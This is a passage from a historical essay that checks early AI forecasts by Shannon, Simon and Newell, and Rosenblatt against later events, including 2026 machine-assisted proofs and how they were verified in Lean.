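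In the same article, Shannon warned against trusting such caution too far. He wrote that prophecies are usually "far too conservative", because forecasters extend a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially. If some measure of computers doubles every two years and has just gone from 1 to 2, a forecaster who expects it to keep adding 1 every two years will predict 12 in twenty years, but it will reach 2,048. He added that forecasters also miss sudden changes in the kind of technology, and predict faster trains when they should predict aeroplanes.

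Muehlhauser concludes that Shannon didn't think human-level AI was plausible within a few decades, and that his expectations look reasonable in hindsight. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known early critic of AI, read Shannon the same way in 1965, citing his panel remarks as the doubts of an insider.

### The unnamed scientist of 1960

One prediction often attributed to Shannon would fit badly with this caution if it were his. It comes from a film about AI that CBS made with MIT and broadcast on 26 October 1960, as Slashdot's *CBS and MIT's 1960 Documentary On AI Is a Gem* recounts. In the film, a scientist says he confidently expects that within "10 or 15 years something will emerge from the laboratories" that is not too far from the robot of science fiction.

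The attribution to Shannon is unconfirmed. MIT's transcript of an excerpt from CBS's *The Thinking Machine* credits the line only to "Scientist 2". MIT's description of the film lists Shannon among several scientists who give their views, along with Arthur Samuel and Jerome Wiesner, the MIT professor who talks to the presenter. They would be easy to mix up because people also share short clips from the period, such as the one in Boing Boing's *Claude Shannon, Jerome Wiesner and Oliver Selfridge in a 1960s AI documentary* (2016). A log of an AI agent's web searches, printed in *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (2025), credits the line to Wiesner, but this is weak evidence because the agent's query already assumed he was the speaker.

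The prediction that a robot like those in science fiction would arrive between 1970 and 1975 was wrong, whoever made it. In those years, the robot Shakey took hours to push a few blocks, and managed it only when things went very well. If it was Shannon who made the prediction, he was much more optimistic about robots in 1960 than his later remarks suggest. He would not quite have contradicted himself, though, because a science-fiction robot can walk and talk without being smarter than its owner.

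### The four goals for 2001

Soni and Goodman report that in 1984 Shannon finally gave a date, listing four goals he thought computer scientists might hope to reach by 2001. Because these were goals rather than forecasts, and he gave no probabilities, a missed one isn't a false prediction. But they show what he thought was worth attempting in seventeen years.

| Goal | Reached by 2001? | Reached by December 2026? |
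|---|---|---|
| A chess program becomes world champion | In substance | Yes |
| The *New Yorker* accepts a program's poem | No | No confirmed case |
| A program proves the Riemann hypothesis | No | Yes, in November 2026 |
| A stock-picking program beats the prime rate by 50% | Depends what he meant | Depends what he meant |

Soni and Goodman judge Shannon about half right, counting his predictions about chess and stocks as correct. Counting chess is reasonable, since a computer beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, although it did not receive the title.

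The claim about stocks is more doubtful. Their evidence is that computers now conduct most of the world's stock trading, but carrying out trades is a different job from picking good stocks. The goal is also ambiguous. If the prime rate, the interest banks charge their most reliable borrowers, is 8%, then beating it by 50% could mean earning 12% a year or 58%. A fund that simply held the whole American market earned more than 12% a year in the 1990s, so reaching the lower figure would show little skill at picking stocks. Hardly anyone has sustained a 58% return for long.

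Shannon called this the "most important" goal, possibly jokingly. He had been a very successful stock investor, and he told Liversidge three years later that the mathematics mattered less than the people and the product. He also thought short-term price movements were very hard to predict.

Porter and Machery showed in an experiment that ordinary readers can't tell a language model's poems from those of famous poets. But Shannon's test required a poetry editor to approve the poem, and an editor is harder to please and may care a good deal about where the poem came from.

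### How the Riemann hypothesis fell

Proving the Riemann hypothesis was the one goal of the four that generations of mathematicians had already failed to achieve. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function equals zero at some well-understood points, which mathematicians call trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that all the other zeros lie on a single line in the complex plane, the one with real part ½. If it is true, the number of primes below *x* never differs from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of *x*.

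On 12 August 2026, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Anthropic's model Claude had not proved the Riemann hypothesis, though it had made significant progress on a related problem. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, quoted him as seeing in the work "one dawn across science of something far greater".

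*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes how the proof came about. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. The argument descends from a method used to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. That method relies on polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. "Many times over" has no obvious meaning among the ordinary whole numbers, and Alpöge credits the program Claude with the decisive idea for a substitute. The substitute uses a long chain of "theta lifts", which carry functions from one group of symmetries to another. Alpöge admits that he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument, so it seems fair to count this as the proof by a program that Shannon asked for.

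A prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge didn't publish it. He released the proof only as code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, in 175,187 files with about 17 million lines. Nobody could read all that, but readers don't need to, because a small core program, the kernel, tests every step against a fixed set of logical rules. If it accepts them all, the theorem follows from the axioms, however anyone found the proof.

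A few things could still go wrong, and volunteers checked for them in about a day. The formal statement might not mean what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, so they relied on an expert-vetted definition that was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The code might prove a different statement that only looked the same, so they compared the statements with two independent tools, which found an exact match. A checker might have a bug, so they ran several, written in different programming languages. Two of these checkers have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof. The files might also contain malicious code that interfered with the checking, so the volunteers checked an inert export of the proof, where such code couldn't run. They published the results on 21 November in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)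 and declared "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks on computers at the University of Waterloo. Every file compiled, the result depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and an independently written kernel checked 1,484,729 declarations without finding an error. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein checked that too, and six kernels accepted it.

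People are taking longer to understand the proof. Two days after the announcement, Maier noted that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from start to finish. Rubinstein's guide in ordinary mathematical language is 265 pages long and still leaves thirteen of its steps unproved, although Lean has checked the whole argument.

Shannon had expected something like this. In the answer that appears only in the *Omni* text, he said he could see computers proving theorems "that nobody's proved", but not yet creating theories or discovering a new branch of mathematics. He thought that was more like writing a play and would be "a lot longer in coming". His prediction about proofs has come true. Mathematicians will have to understand the proof before they can say whether Claude's idea opens a new branch. Shannon had hoped the goal would take 17 years from the day he set it, but it took 42.

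### Where his dates conflict

Shannon gave inconsistent estimates of when machines might overtake people in general. In 1963 he said it was a long way off, if it ever came, and in 1987 he said it might be possible within a century or so. He gave his shortest estimate on 2 November 1989. Horgan, in *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, quotes him as finding it "certainly plausible" that "in a few decades machines will be beyond humans", though he said they were not yet at the human level and even copying human vision remained a formidable task.

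The century Shannon gave in 1987 ends in 2087, and the few decades he gave in 1989 end between 2019 and 2039, if he meant three to five. Both answers can be true, because something can be plausible in a few decades and possible at any time within a century. He never named a most likely date, so nobody can tell how much he had changed his mind. Machines do not yet do almost everything better than people, but neither period has fully passed.

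Shannon's change of view since 1963 is easier to understand, because he had based his earlier caution on the machines of the time, and machines were far better a quarter of a century later. According to Soni and Goodman, he also didn't expect a computer to pass Turing's test in his lifetime, and he died some two decades before one did.

His statements about machines taking over are harder to reconcile. In 1984 he wrote that reaching his four goals could begin a "phase-out" of the human race in favour of the computer. Five years later Horgan asked whether he worried about machines taking over some human functions. Shannon said he wasn't really worried about a takeover and that "so long as we build them, they won't take over". He gave no argument for this in the published excerpts, and it doesn't answer Wiener's warning, which was about machines that people had built. In another late interview,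 which Soni and Goodman quote, Shannon expected people to invent machines smarter than themselves, "and so we're no longer useful". The death notice that Fehlinger forwarded mentions a long fight with Alzheimer's disease, so small differences between the late interviews may not mean much, although his answers to Liversidge and Horgan are quick and coherent.

### Joker, materialist or partisan

Much in Shannon's life suggests he was joking. He juggled on a unicycle in the corridors of Bell Labs, built a calculator that worked in Roman numerals, and made a machine whose only function was to reach out a mechanical hand and switch itself off. *Omni* printed a laugh after his line about the machines' side. But Betty Shannon's interruption suggests the line wasn't just a passing quip. If people got angry when he said it, he must have said it more than once, and he presumably knew its effect. He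 may have enjoyed teasing them and still have meant it.

His materialism about minds is much easier to establish, because he stated it in earnest more than once. He told Liversidge that he was an atheist, that he believed in evolution, and that people are "basically machines", though far more complex than any they had yet made. When Horgan asked him whether machines could think, he said "You bet", since the two of them were machines and "we both think, don't we?" In 1961 he had made a similar point more carefully, as a conditional. Someone who believes this has no reason to suppose that the human brain is the best possible thinking machine, which may be why the comparison with dogs didn't seem to trouble him. Still, the belief supports only the possibility of better machines and gives no reason to be pleased about them.

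Even so, Shannon was sincerely enthusiastic about machines, and he expected people to benefit from them. Soni and Goodman quote him as saying that his fondest dream was to build a machine that "really thinks", learns and talks with people. In a profile in *Vogue*, he said that machines would be "a boon to humanity" in the long run, and that the point was to make them so as quickly as possible.

Shannon plainly preferred computers to people only in the 1984 passage, where he contrasted the "stupid, entropy-increasing, and militant human race" with a more logical, friendlier species that saved energy. Soni and Goodman think he was only half joking, but the physics suggests he was mostly joking. Entropy is roughly a measure of disorder, and computers increase it by giving off heat, just as people do. Shannon had built his most famous theory around a quantity of the same name, and he told Liversidge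 that he was a firm believer in the increase of entropy, so he can't have thought that computers were exempt. He very probably meant it when he said that machines could outdo people and that he would enjoy watching them try, but the evidence that he wanted them to replace people comes from one sentence that includes a joke about entropy.

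## What became of Simon and Newell's predictions of 1957?

Herbert Simon announced his four best-known predictions on 14 November 1957, in a banquet address to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research uses mathematics to plan things such as factory schedules and stock levels. Simon read the address, but he and Allen Newell had worked out its content together, and they published it the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

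### The banquet address

Simon told his audience that their methods worked only on "well-structured" problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Executives mostly face other kinds of problems. Simon's example, in extracts reprinted by the blog Conversable Economist, is a manager drafting a sick-leave policy, who "is searching for words, not numbers". Operations research had so far helped the production-scheduling clerk more than the vice-president. Simon thought heuristic programming would now let computers work on the vice-president's problems too.

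Simon warned that successful examples were "still very few". Oliver Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen had written a program that learned to tell the letters O and A apart. Another program designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, one played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several handled the rudiments of chess. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was composing music using what Simon believed was the counterpoint of Palestrina, the sixteenth-century composer. "A competent judge" had told him the music was aesthetically interesting.

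His main evidence was his own group's Logic Theory Machine, usually called the Logic Theorist. The group had tested it on *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. According to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems, and one of its proofs was more elegant than Whitehead and Russell's. Its makers submitted an article about this to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* with the program as a co-author, but the journal rejected it. These were real achievements, but all 52 theorems were elementary and logicians already knew them.

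Simon then said what he expected within ten years, which means by November 1967:

1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
4. Psychologists would express most of their theories as computer programs, or as "qualitative statements" about what such programs are like.

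Simon summed up by saying that the world now had machines "that think, that learn, and that create". This claim about the machines of 1957 caused at least as much controversy as the predictions.

### Bellman's letter

Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, where Newell also worked, sent the journal a letter of protest in March 1958. Bellman had invented dynamic programming, a way of solving multi-stage problems by breaking them into smaller ones, so he knew what computers of the time could do. The psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, quote him calling it "irresponsible" to apply words like "think" to machines "without a careful statement as to what is meant".

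Bellman also made fun of the predictions. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) quotes his advice that anyone who wants to be a prophet with honour in his own time should follow the "Principle of Optimism", which is "Never make negative predictions." The name is a play on the "principle of optimality" in his own work. He presumably meant that people admire a forecaster who promises great things well before there are any results.

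The journal printed Simon and Newell's reply, listed as *Letter to the Editor* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They took Bellman to be calling their predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered each charge in turn. They wrote that they had not explained their terms because the terms meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

This is a better answer for "think" than it looks. If a student finds a proof of a theorem in *Principia*, we don't need a definition to say she has been thinking. But when we use these words about people, they imply a more general ability. Somebody who can learn checkers can also learn French or how to drive, while Arthur Samuel's checkers program could learn only checkers. A listener who took "learn" in its full human sense would have imagined a much more general machine than any that existed. Bellman was asking for that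 missing qualification, and he was refused it.

### Chess

In a 1994 interview, Simon said that three of his four predictions had come true on time, all but the one about chess. In 2019, Acquisition Talk counted only the chess prediction as a success after more than sixty years. Both verdicts are possible because chess is the only one of the four whose outcome is hard to dispute.

Simon and Newell's prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years failed by a wide margin. In 1967 Richard Greenblatt's program at MIT, the strongest at the time, played about as well as an ordinary club member. Their exception for rules barring computers from competition doesn't excuse the failure, because computers played too poorly to win the title anyway.

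IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match that ended on 11 May 1997, thirty-nine and a half years after the banquet. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version the year before. Crocker (1997), in an internet discussion that October, objected that one match didn't make Deep Blue champion. He thought it would have lost in the preliminary rounds of the championship, because its makers had tuned it to beat one man. That may be the right reading of "the world's chess champion", but it puts the achievement only a few years later. In 2006 another program, Deep Fritz, beat Kasparov's successor, Vladimir Kramnik, without losing a game.

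Simon wanted to find the rules of thumb that expert players use and put them into a program. He later estimated that grandmasters seldom consider more than a hundred possibilities before a move. Deep Blue won with a different method and could examine about 200 million positions a second. Joe Hoane, one of its programmers, said it was "not an artificial intelligence project in any way" (quoted by Gigerenzer and Goldstein). Google's AlphaZero, which learned chess in 2017 by playing millions of games against itself, was closer to Simon's idea in that it examined far fewer positions than Deep Blue, but it learned nothing from human experts.

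Someone who knew chess well could have seen in the 1950s that ten years was too short. Hans Berliner, a strong player who later won the world correspondence championship, had read about the program that Newell, Shaw and Simon were writing at RAND. In a memoir reprinted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, he recalls laughing at the prediction. The program had never played a tournament game, and he saw nothing in it "resembling the kind of play that was required" even of a master. Simon later conceded that a ten-year-old, "a pretty bright one", had beaten the program.

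### An important new theorem

No computer had discovered and proved an important new theorem by 1967. The nearest candidate is probably SAM's lemma, a minor result in algebra that an interactive program helped its users prove in the mid-1960s. The prediction did come true later, but the date depends on what "discover" and "important" mean.

Simon suggested what he meant by "discover" in the talk itself, where he stressed that the Logic Theorist discovered proofs and did not merely verify them, which he thought a simple procedure could do. By that standard, the most famous computer proof of the twentieth century doesn't count. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. The theorem was new and important, but Appel and Haken found the argument themselves, reducing the problem to nearly 2,000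 arrangements of countries that a computer then checked.

In 1996 William McCune's program EQP, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, found its own proof that two sets of algebraic rules, one due to Herbert Robbins and the other to George Boole, describe the same structures. Mathematicians had been trying to settle this since the 1930s, so the theorem was new, and it was a discovery in Simon's sense. But not much else in mathematics depended on it, so it does not fulfill the prediction on a strict reading of "important".

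The first result with a strong claim to both words answered a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946: given *n* points in a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? As OpenAI explained in its announcement, a row of points gives *n* − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2*n*. A carefully rescaled grid gives *n* to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n*, where *C* is a constant. Since *C*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, this is only slightly faster than linear growth. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. An OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows.

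Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that OpenAI's proof was the first by an AI that would probably have appeared in the field's top journal if people had produced it alone. That is about as good a test of importance as anyone could have agreed on in 1957. The model needed only a straightforward query to produce the proof. On this reading, Simon's prediction came true, but it took nearly seventy years instead of the ten he expected.

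Larger results followed within months, including the Riemann hypothesis. In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported questions about the unpublished research of outside mathematicians. If a decisive idea came from those mathematicians, the model proved the theorem but did not quite discover it, so the dispute over credit also affects whether the result fits Simon's prediction that a computer would "discover and prove" an important theorem.

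A stricter sense of "discover" requires a machine to find out what is true as well as how to prove it. Claude proved a statement that Riemann had already written down. The matrix multiplication result of November 2026 comes closer to meeting this requirement, because most researchers had guessed the wrong answer.

A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices the way schools teach takes *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A large matrix can be treated as a two-by-two table of smaller ones, so applying his method repeatedly lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Decades of work brought it down to about 2.37. The exponent can't be lower than 2, because the answer alone has *n*² entries. Many researchers expected someone to reach 2 eventually.

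In October, OpenAI published a method for multiplying matrices with exponent 9/4. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gave an outside researcher's account of it on the 27th. On 24 November, OpenAI released a 111-page paper by the model with a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that this makes the long-standing conjecture of an exponent of 2 false. For two matrices with 10,000 rows each, ignoring constant factors, the school method takes a trillion steps, an exponent of 2.37 takes about three billion, and 9/4 takes one billion. An exponent of 2 would have taken a hundred million steps, which the proof rules out.

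The model's proof came with a version for the proof checker Lean. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild in which two separately written checkers accepted all 95,910 declarations.

People had chosen the question, but the same paper also contains an important theorem that nobody had requested. While proving its lower bound, the model showed that any circuit for deciding whether all the items in a list are different must grow faster than the list. For *n* items, the bound is *n* times a power of log *n*. Earlier researchers had only proved bounds proportional to *n* for problems of this kind. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reported that nobody at OpenAI noticed the theorem until two outside mathematicians pointed it out.

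### Music

Simon always maintained that the music prediction came true within the ten years. In *Herbert A. Simon*, an interview for *Omni*, he told Stewart (1994) that his evidence was the *Illiac Suite* and the *Computer Cantata*. Lejaren Hiller produced both by computer at the University of Illinois, the first with Leonard Isaacson and the second with Robert Baker. Simon had played recordings to several professional musicians without telling them what the music was, and they found it aesthetically interesting. He answered "Not at all" when Stewart suggested that this was rather subjective.

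Playing the music blind was a good idea, but a few musicians whom Simon picked himself, and who were perhaps being polite to him, are not "critics", and "interesting" is much weaker than "considerable aesthetic value". In the 1957 talk, Simon had also already cited the ILLIAC's music, and a competent judge's opinion that it was aesthetically interesting, as evidence for his forecast. If that opinion was enough, the prediction was already true when he made it. He must therefore have meant something more, and nothing he mentioned in 1994 shows that this stronger prediction came true.

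The question became harder to dismiss in 1997, when an audience at the University of Oregon heard a piece by Bach, an imitation by a music professor and an imitation by EMI, a program that the composer David Cope had written. The audience took the program's piece for the real Bach. But listeners are not critics, and a successful imitation owes much of its value to the original. It seems safe to say only that the prediction was false in 1967 and that a weak version had come true by the end of the century. Nobody can date the strong version, because Simon didn't say how many critics it would take.

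### Psychology

The fourth prediction sounds odd today, but it was probably the one that mattered most to Simon, and he meant it literally. A physicist's theory is a set of equations that give the state of a system at the next moment, and Simon thought a program that simulates thought is a theory in the same sense. He later objected when Gigerenzer and Goldstein called the mind-as-computer idea a metaphor.

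His group's General Problem Solver shows how this was supposed to work. Given the problem of getting to the airport, the program compares the current location with the destination and searches for something that reduces that kind of difference. It selects a taxi, then searches for a way to get one and selects the telephone. A psychologist can give a person the same kind of problem, ask her to think aloud, and check whether she takes the same steps. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wanted a theory of problem solving to predict how well a person does on a given task, identify the processes she uses, and predict side effects that nobody designed it to produce.

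Psychologists were slow to take up computer simulation of thinking. Gigerenzer and Goldstein read the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder George Miller was sympathetic to the idea, and found few papers on computer simulation in the 1960s. The Center was still running no simulations of thinking in 1969. Its computer was used for an average of 83 hours a week in 1965–66, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Simon recalled that even at Carnegie, where grant money was available, most of the younger psychologists "did not become believers".

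So the prediction was false in 1967. The idea spread in the late 1970s, when psychologists began to get their own computers, and much of the field came to describe memory and attention as information processing. The second half of the prediction, about "qualitative statements", is loose enough to cover much of that work, but it is hard to apply to most of social or clinical psychology. Simon conceded to Stewart that people "could quibble about the word *most*", but the word matters, because without it the prediction is only that some psychologists would agree with him.

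### "Any work that a man can do"

None of the four predictions amounts to human-level AI. To show that Simon predicted it, people quote a sentence he wrote in 1960, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser found the surrounding passage and came to doubt that Simon meant anything like human-level AI. Simon began the quoted sentence with "Technologically". He began the next with "Economically", and wrote that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face service.

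Comparative advantage is the economists' principle that work should go to whoever gives up least by doing it, even if someone else does it better. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, by the economist Langlois (2002), discusses an illustration Simon gave in another paper of 1960. Suppose computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic, but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Suppose also that a firm has one computer and a hundred clerks, each of whom can either do one account or type one letter in an hour.

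| Who does what, for one hour | Accounts | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Machine types letters, clerks do accounts | 100 | 100 |
| Machine does accounts, clerks type letters | 1,000 | 100 |

The machine is far better at both jobs, but the firm should still leave the letters to the clerks, because it then gets just as many letters and ten times as many accounts. Typing a letter takes the machine as long as doing ten accounts, but it takes a clerk only as long as doing one.

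However, the clerks' jobs depend on the machine being scarce. If the firm can hire a second machine for $50 an hour, that machine types letters for 50 cents each. A clerk who types one letter an hour can then compete only by working for 50 cents an hour. The principle guarantees that there is always a best use for people, but it does not guarantee that the pay will be enough to live on.

Simon's appeal to comparative advantage also doesn't support Muehlhauser's doubt. People can have a comparative advantage in dictation even if a machine is a hundred times better at it, so someone can believe in comparative advantage and still believe that machines will do everything better. Simon was using the idea to explain what people would do for a living once machines could do any job. Langlois reads him this way too, and quotes two more sentences that are hard to interpret modestly. Simon expected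 that in "much less than twenty-five years" it would be technically possible for machines to take over "any and all human functions" in an organization. He also wrote of duplicating the brain's problem solving that "it would be surprising if it were not accomplished within the next decade".

Simon made his prediction of human-level AI in 1960, not 1957, and he expected it by about 1980. He was predicting only what machines would be able to do, and he cautioned that this did not establish how people would use them. He was wrong about the date by decades, since even in 2026 no machine can do all the work that a person can do.

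Simon's forecast of who would do which jobs turned out much better, and Langlois thinks it holds up "remarkably well". Simon expected people to move out of routine production and into maintenance, design, management and personal service. He thought machines were much further from replacing "the eyes, the hands, and the legs" than from replacing the brain's problem solving, and he listed driving earth-moving equipment among the jobs that people would keep. He still held this view in 1983. Staples (1983) reports in *Computer intelligence* that he told a business club it was easier to automate a college professor than a bulldozer operator. But people mostly kept those jobs because machines could not do them at all for most of the period, whereas Simon had expected people to keep them because of comparative advantage.

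### Simon's defence

Simon was still defending the predictions forty years later, and he had more than one defence.

When Berliner raised the subject, Simon told him that science needed such predictions because they "galvanized the field toward certain important goals". His claim has some merit. In 1967, the year the chess prediction expired, Simon met Berliner at a conference and encouraged him to come to Carnegie. Berliner entered as a graduate student in 1969 and became one of the leading chess programmers. Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell also worked on chess machines there and later built Deep Blue at IBM. But a prediction made to motivate people only has to be exciting, so Simon's defence also gives listeners a reason not to believe his bold forecasts.

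Simon gave Stewart another explanation for the chess prediction, which he called his "alibi": he had thought the field so exciting that many more people would work on it, and they didn't. More effort would surely have produced better programs, but not Deep Blue by 1967, because no computer of that time was remotely fast enough to search as it did. Simon's explanation therefore holds only if a program that played as humans do could have won instead. Berliner, who spent years on that approach, concluded that it had no hope of succeeding until neural nets could learn.

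In the same interview Simon said he had been "off by a factor of four" and that a computer would take 40 years to become champion. Forty years from 1957 is 1997, so his revised forecast was right to the year. It was also much easier to make than the original, because the machines were already very strong by 1994.

As for the other three, his memory had changed them.

| Subject | Printed in 1958 | As Simon put it in 1994 |
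|---|---|---|
| Theorem | "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | "a significant mathematical theorem would be proved" |
| Music | "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | "music of aesthetic interest" |
| Psychology | Programs, or qualitative statements about programs | Programs only |

The reworded psychology prediction is harder to satisfy, so Simon doesn't seem to have weakened the predictions on purpose. But the theorem no longer has to be new or discovered by the machine, and critics no longer have to accept the music. He needed those changes to count the theorem and the music as successes.

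On 24 September 1998, William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the State University of New York at Buffalo, emailed Simon to ask where he had published the chess prediction. Simon replied within about an hour with the reference and urged Rapaport to read the whole article for the reasons behind the predictions (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in an equivalent position he would make them again, for the same reasons.

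He was joking about himself there, but he evidently meant the rest. As a list of things computers would eventually do, the predictions look better now than they did in 1998, especially the one about theorems. But he had said they would all come true within ten years, and none had by November 1967.

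## What did Rosenblatt, Minsky and McCarthy promise, and are the quotations sound?

Simon published his predictions and defended them for forty years, so we know he made them. We are less certain what Frank Rosenblatt, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy predicted, because the boldest forecasts credited to them come from accounts by a newspaper reporter, a magazine writer and a younger colleague.

### The perceptron announcement of 1958

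In July 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy had revealed "the embryo of an electronic computer", Rosenblatt's perceptron. Mitchell quotes the sentence in which the Navy expects the computer to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence". The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, describes the report as a brief story deep inside the paper. Other publications were just as excited. *Science* used the headline "Human Brains Replaced?", according to *Investigating AI's Challenges in Reasoning and Explanation from a Historical Perspective* (2023).

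The *Times* sentence reports the Navy's expectation in the reporter's words. The Navy's own account that month, in the Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958), contains strong claims about perception and learning but nothing about walking, reproduction or consciousness. An official may have gone further when talking to reporters, or the reporter may have combined several remarks.

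Rosenblatt probably had something to do with the two strangest items on the list. Popular Science's *From the archives* quotes him as claiming in 1958 that "it would be possible to build brains" that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were conscious of their existence. The phrasing reads like a reporter's paraphrase, but if he said anything of the kind, the reporter didn't invent the subject. Rosenblatt was claiming that some future machine could do these things, while the *Times* reported an expectation that this one would.

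### What the perceptron had done by then

In July 1958 the perceptron existed only as a simulation on an IBM 704 computer, and the Office of Naval Research estimated that the pilot model was about a year from completion. Later writers often miss this. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, for example, treats a *Times* headline of 13 July, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", as a description of the finished machine with its 400 light sensors.

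Rosenblatt (1958) explained the simulated experiments in his laboratory's magazine that summer. Points on the perceptron's artificial retina connect at random to two pools of units. One pool represents the answer "square" and the other "circle", and the pool with the stronger total signal determines the answer. During training, the experimenter forces the right answer, and the active units in that pool gain strength faster than those in the other. A new square tends to activate many of the units that earlier squares strengthened, and fewer of those that circles strengthened, so the perceptron's answer is usually "square".

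Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with 100 units in each pool, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would correctly classify shapes it had been trained on 92% of the time and new ones 85% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. With endless training, both figures would settle at 88.7%, and larger pools would bring them close to 100%. He reported that simulations had confirmed all the main predictions of the theory. The result was important because a machine that can classify shapes not seen in training has done more than memorize, but it was still very far from a machine that could walk and talk.

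There was much less evidence for the claim that the perceptron taught itself. The Office of Naval Research wrote that the simulated system had "in each case" shown that it could. Rosenblatt reported in his article that his original type of perceptron, left without a trainer, ended up giving the same answer to everything. He then proved a theorem that if the strength of the units faded over time, the perceptron would sort its inputs into meaningful classes on its own. He had a program running to simulate this second type, but he reported no results from it. Unless the Navy knew of results that he left out, it was claiming that the simulation had shown something Rosenblatt had proved only mathematically.

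Rosenblatt shares responsibility for that with the Navy. He opened his article by announcing the birth of a machine that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control", and the newsletter contains the same phrase. Whole paragraphs of the two texts match almost word for word, so the Navy very likely worked from material that he or his laboratory supplied.

Rosenblatt's forecasts were more careful than his opening. He wrote that a perceptron could "in principle" read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands. At the next stage, he envisioned a machine that listened to one language and produced another, and one that wrote abstracts for scientists. He placed automatic pilots and a robot passenger for spacecraft in "the more distant future". He added that nobody could really evaluate such speculation yet, that the units had to become far cheaper, and that he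 expected no practical applications soon, "whether the next stage takes two years or ten years".

Neural networks now read handwriting, respond to spoken commands, translate speech and summarize papers, though they have many more layers than the perceptron of 1958. Rosenblatt gave no dates for these uses, so his claims can't be judged on timing. As claims about what was possible, they have held up better than almost anything else the pioneers wrote about applications.

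Rosenblatt (1961), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, looked back on the announcement with some bitterness. He blamed the hostility to the perceptron partly on the popular press, which he said had covered it with the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and he cited an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. He also blamed the lack of mathematical rigour in his own early reports. The third reason, which he thought was perhaps the most important, was that people had taken the perceptron for an attempt at artificial intelligence, when it was "first and foremost a brain model". He was tempted to ask after Neutron and Electron when people asked him how Perceptron was performing today, as if it were one particular machine.

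Rosenblatt's complaint about the headlines is fair, but he was partly responsible for the confusion over his purpose. His 1958 article described a machine and listed future uses for it. He also gave reporters good material, and the historian Mikel Olazaran thought he was a press agent's dream. When *The New Yorker* asked him in 1958 what the perceptron could not do, he named only love, hope and despair, "human nature, in short", though the system had so far only sorted squares from circles.

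### Minsky in 1961 and 1967

In a footnote to the same preface, Rosenblatt recommended an article by Minsky as an entertaining statement of "the views of the loyal opposition". Minsky opposed the perceptron programme but was at least as hopeful as Rosenblatt about intelligent machines.

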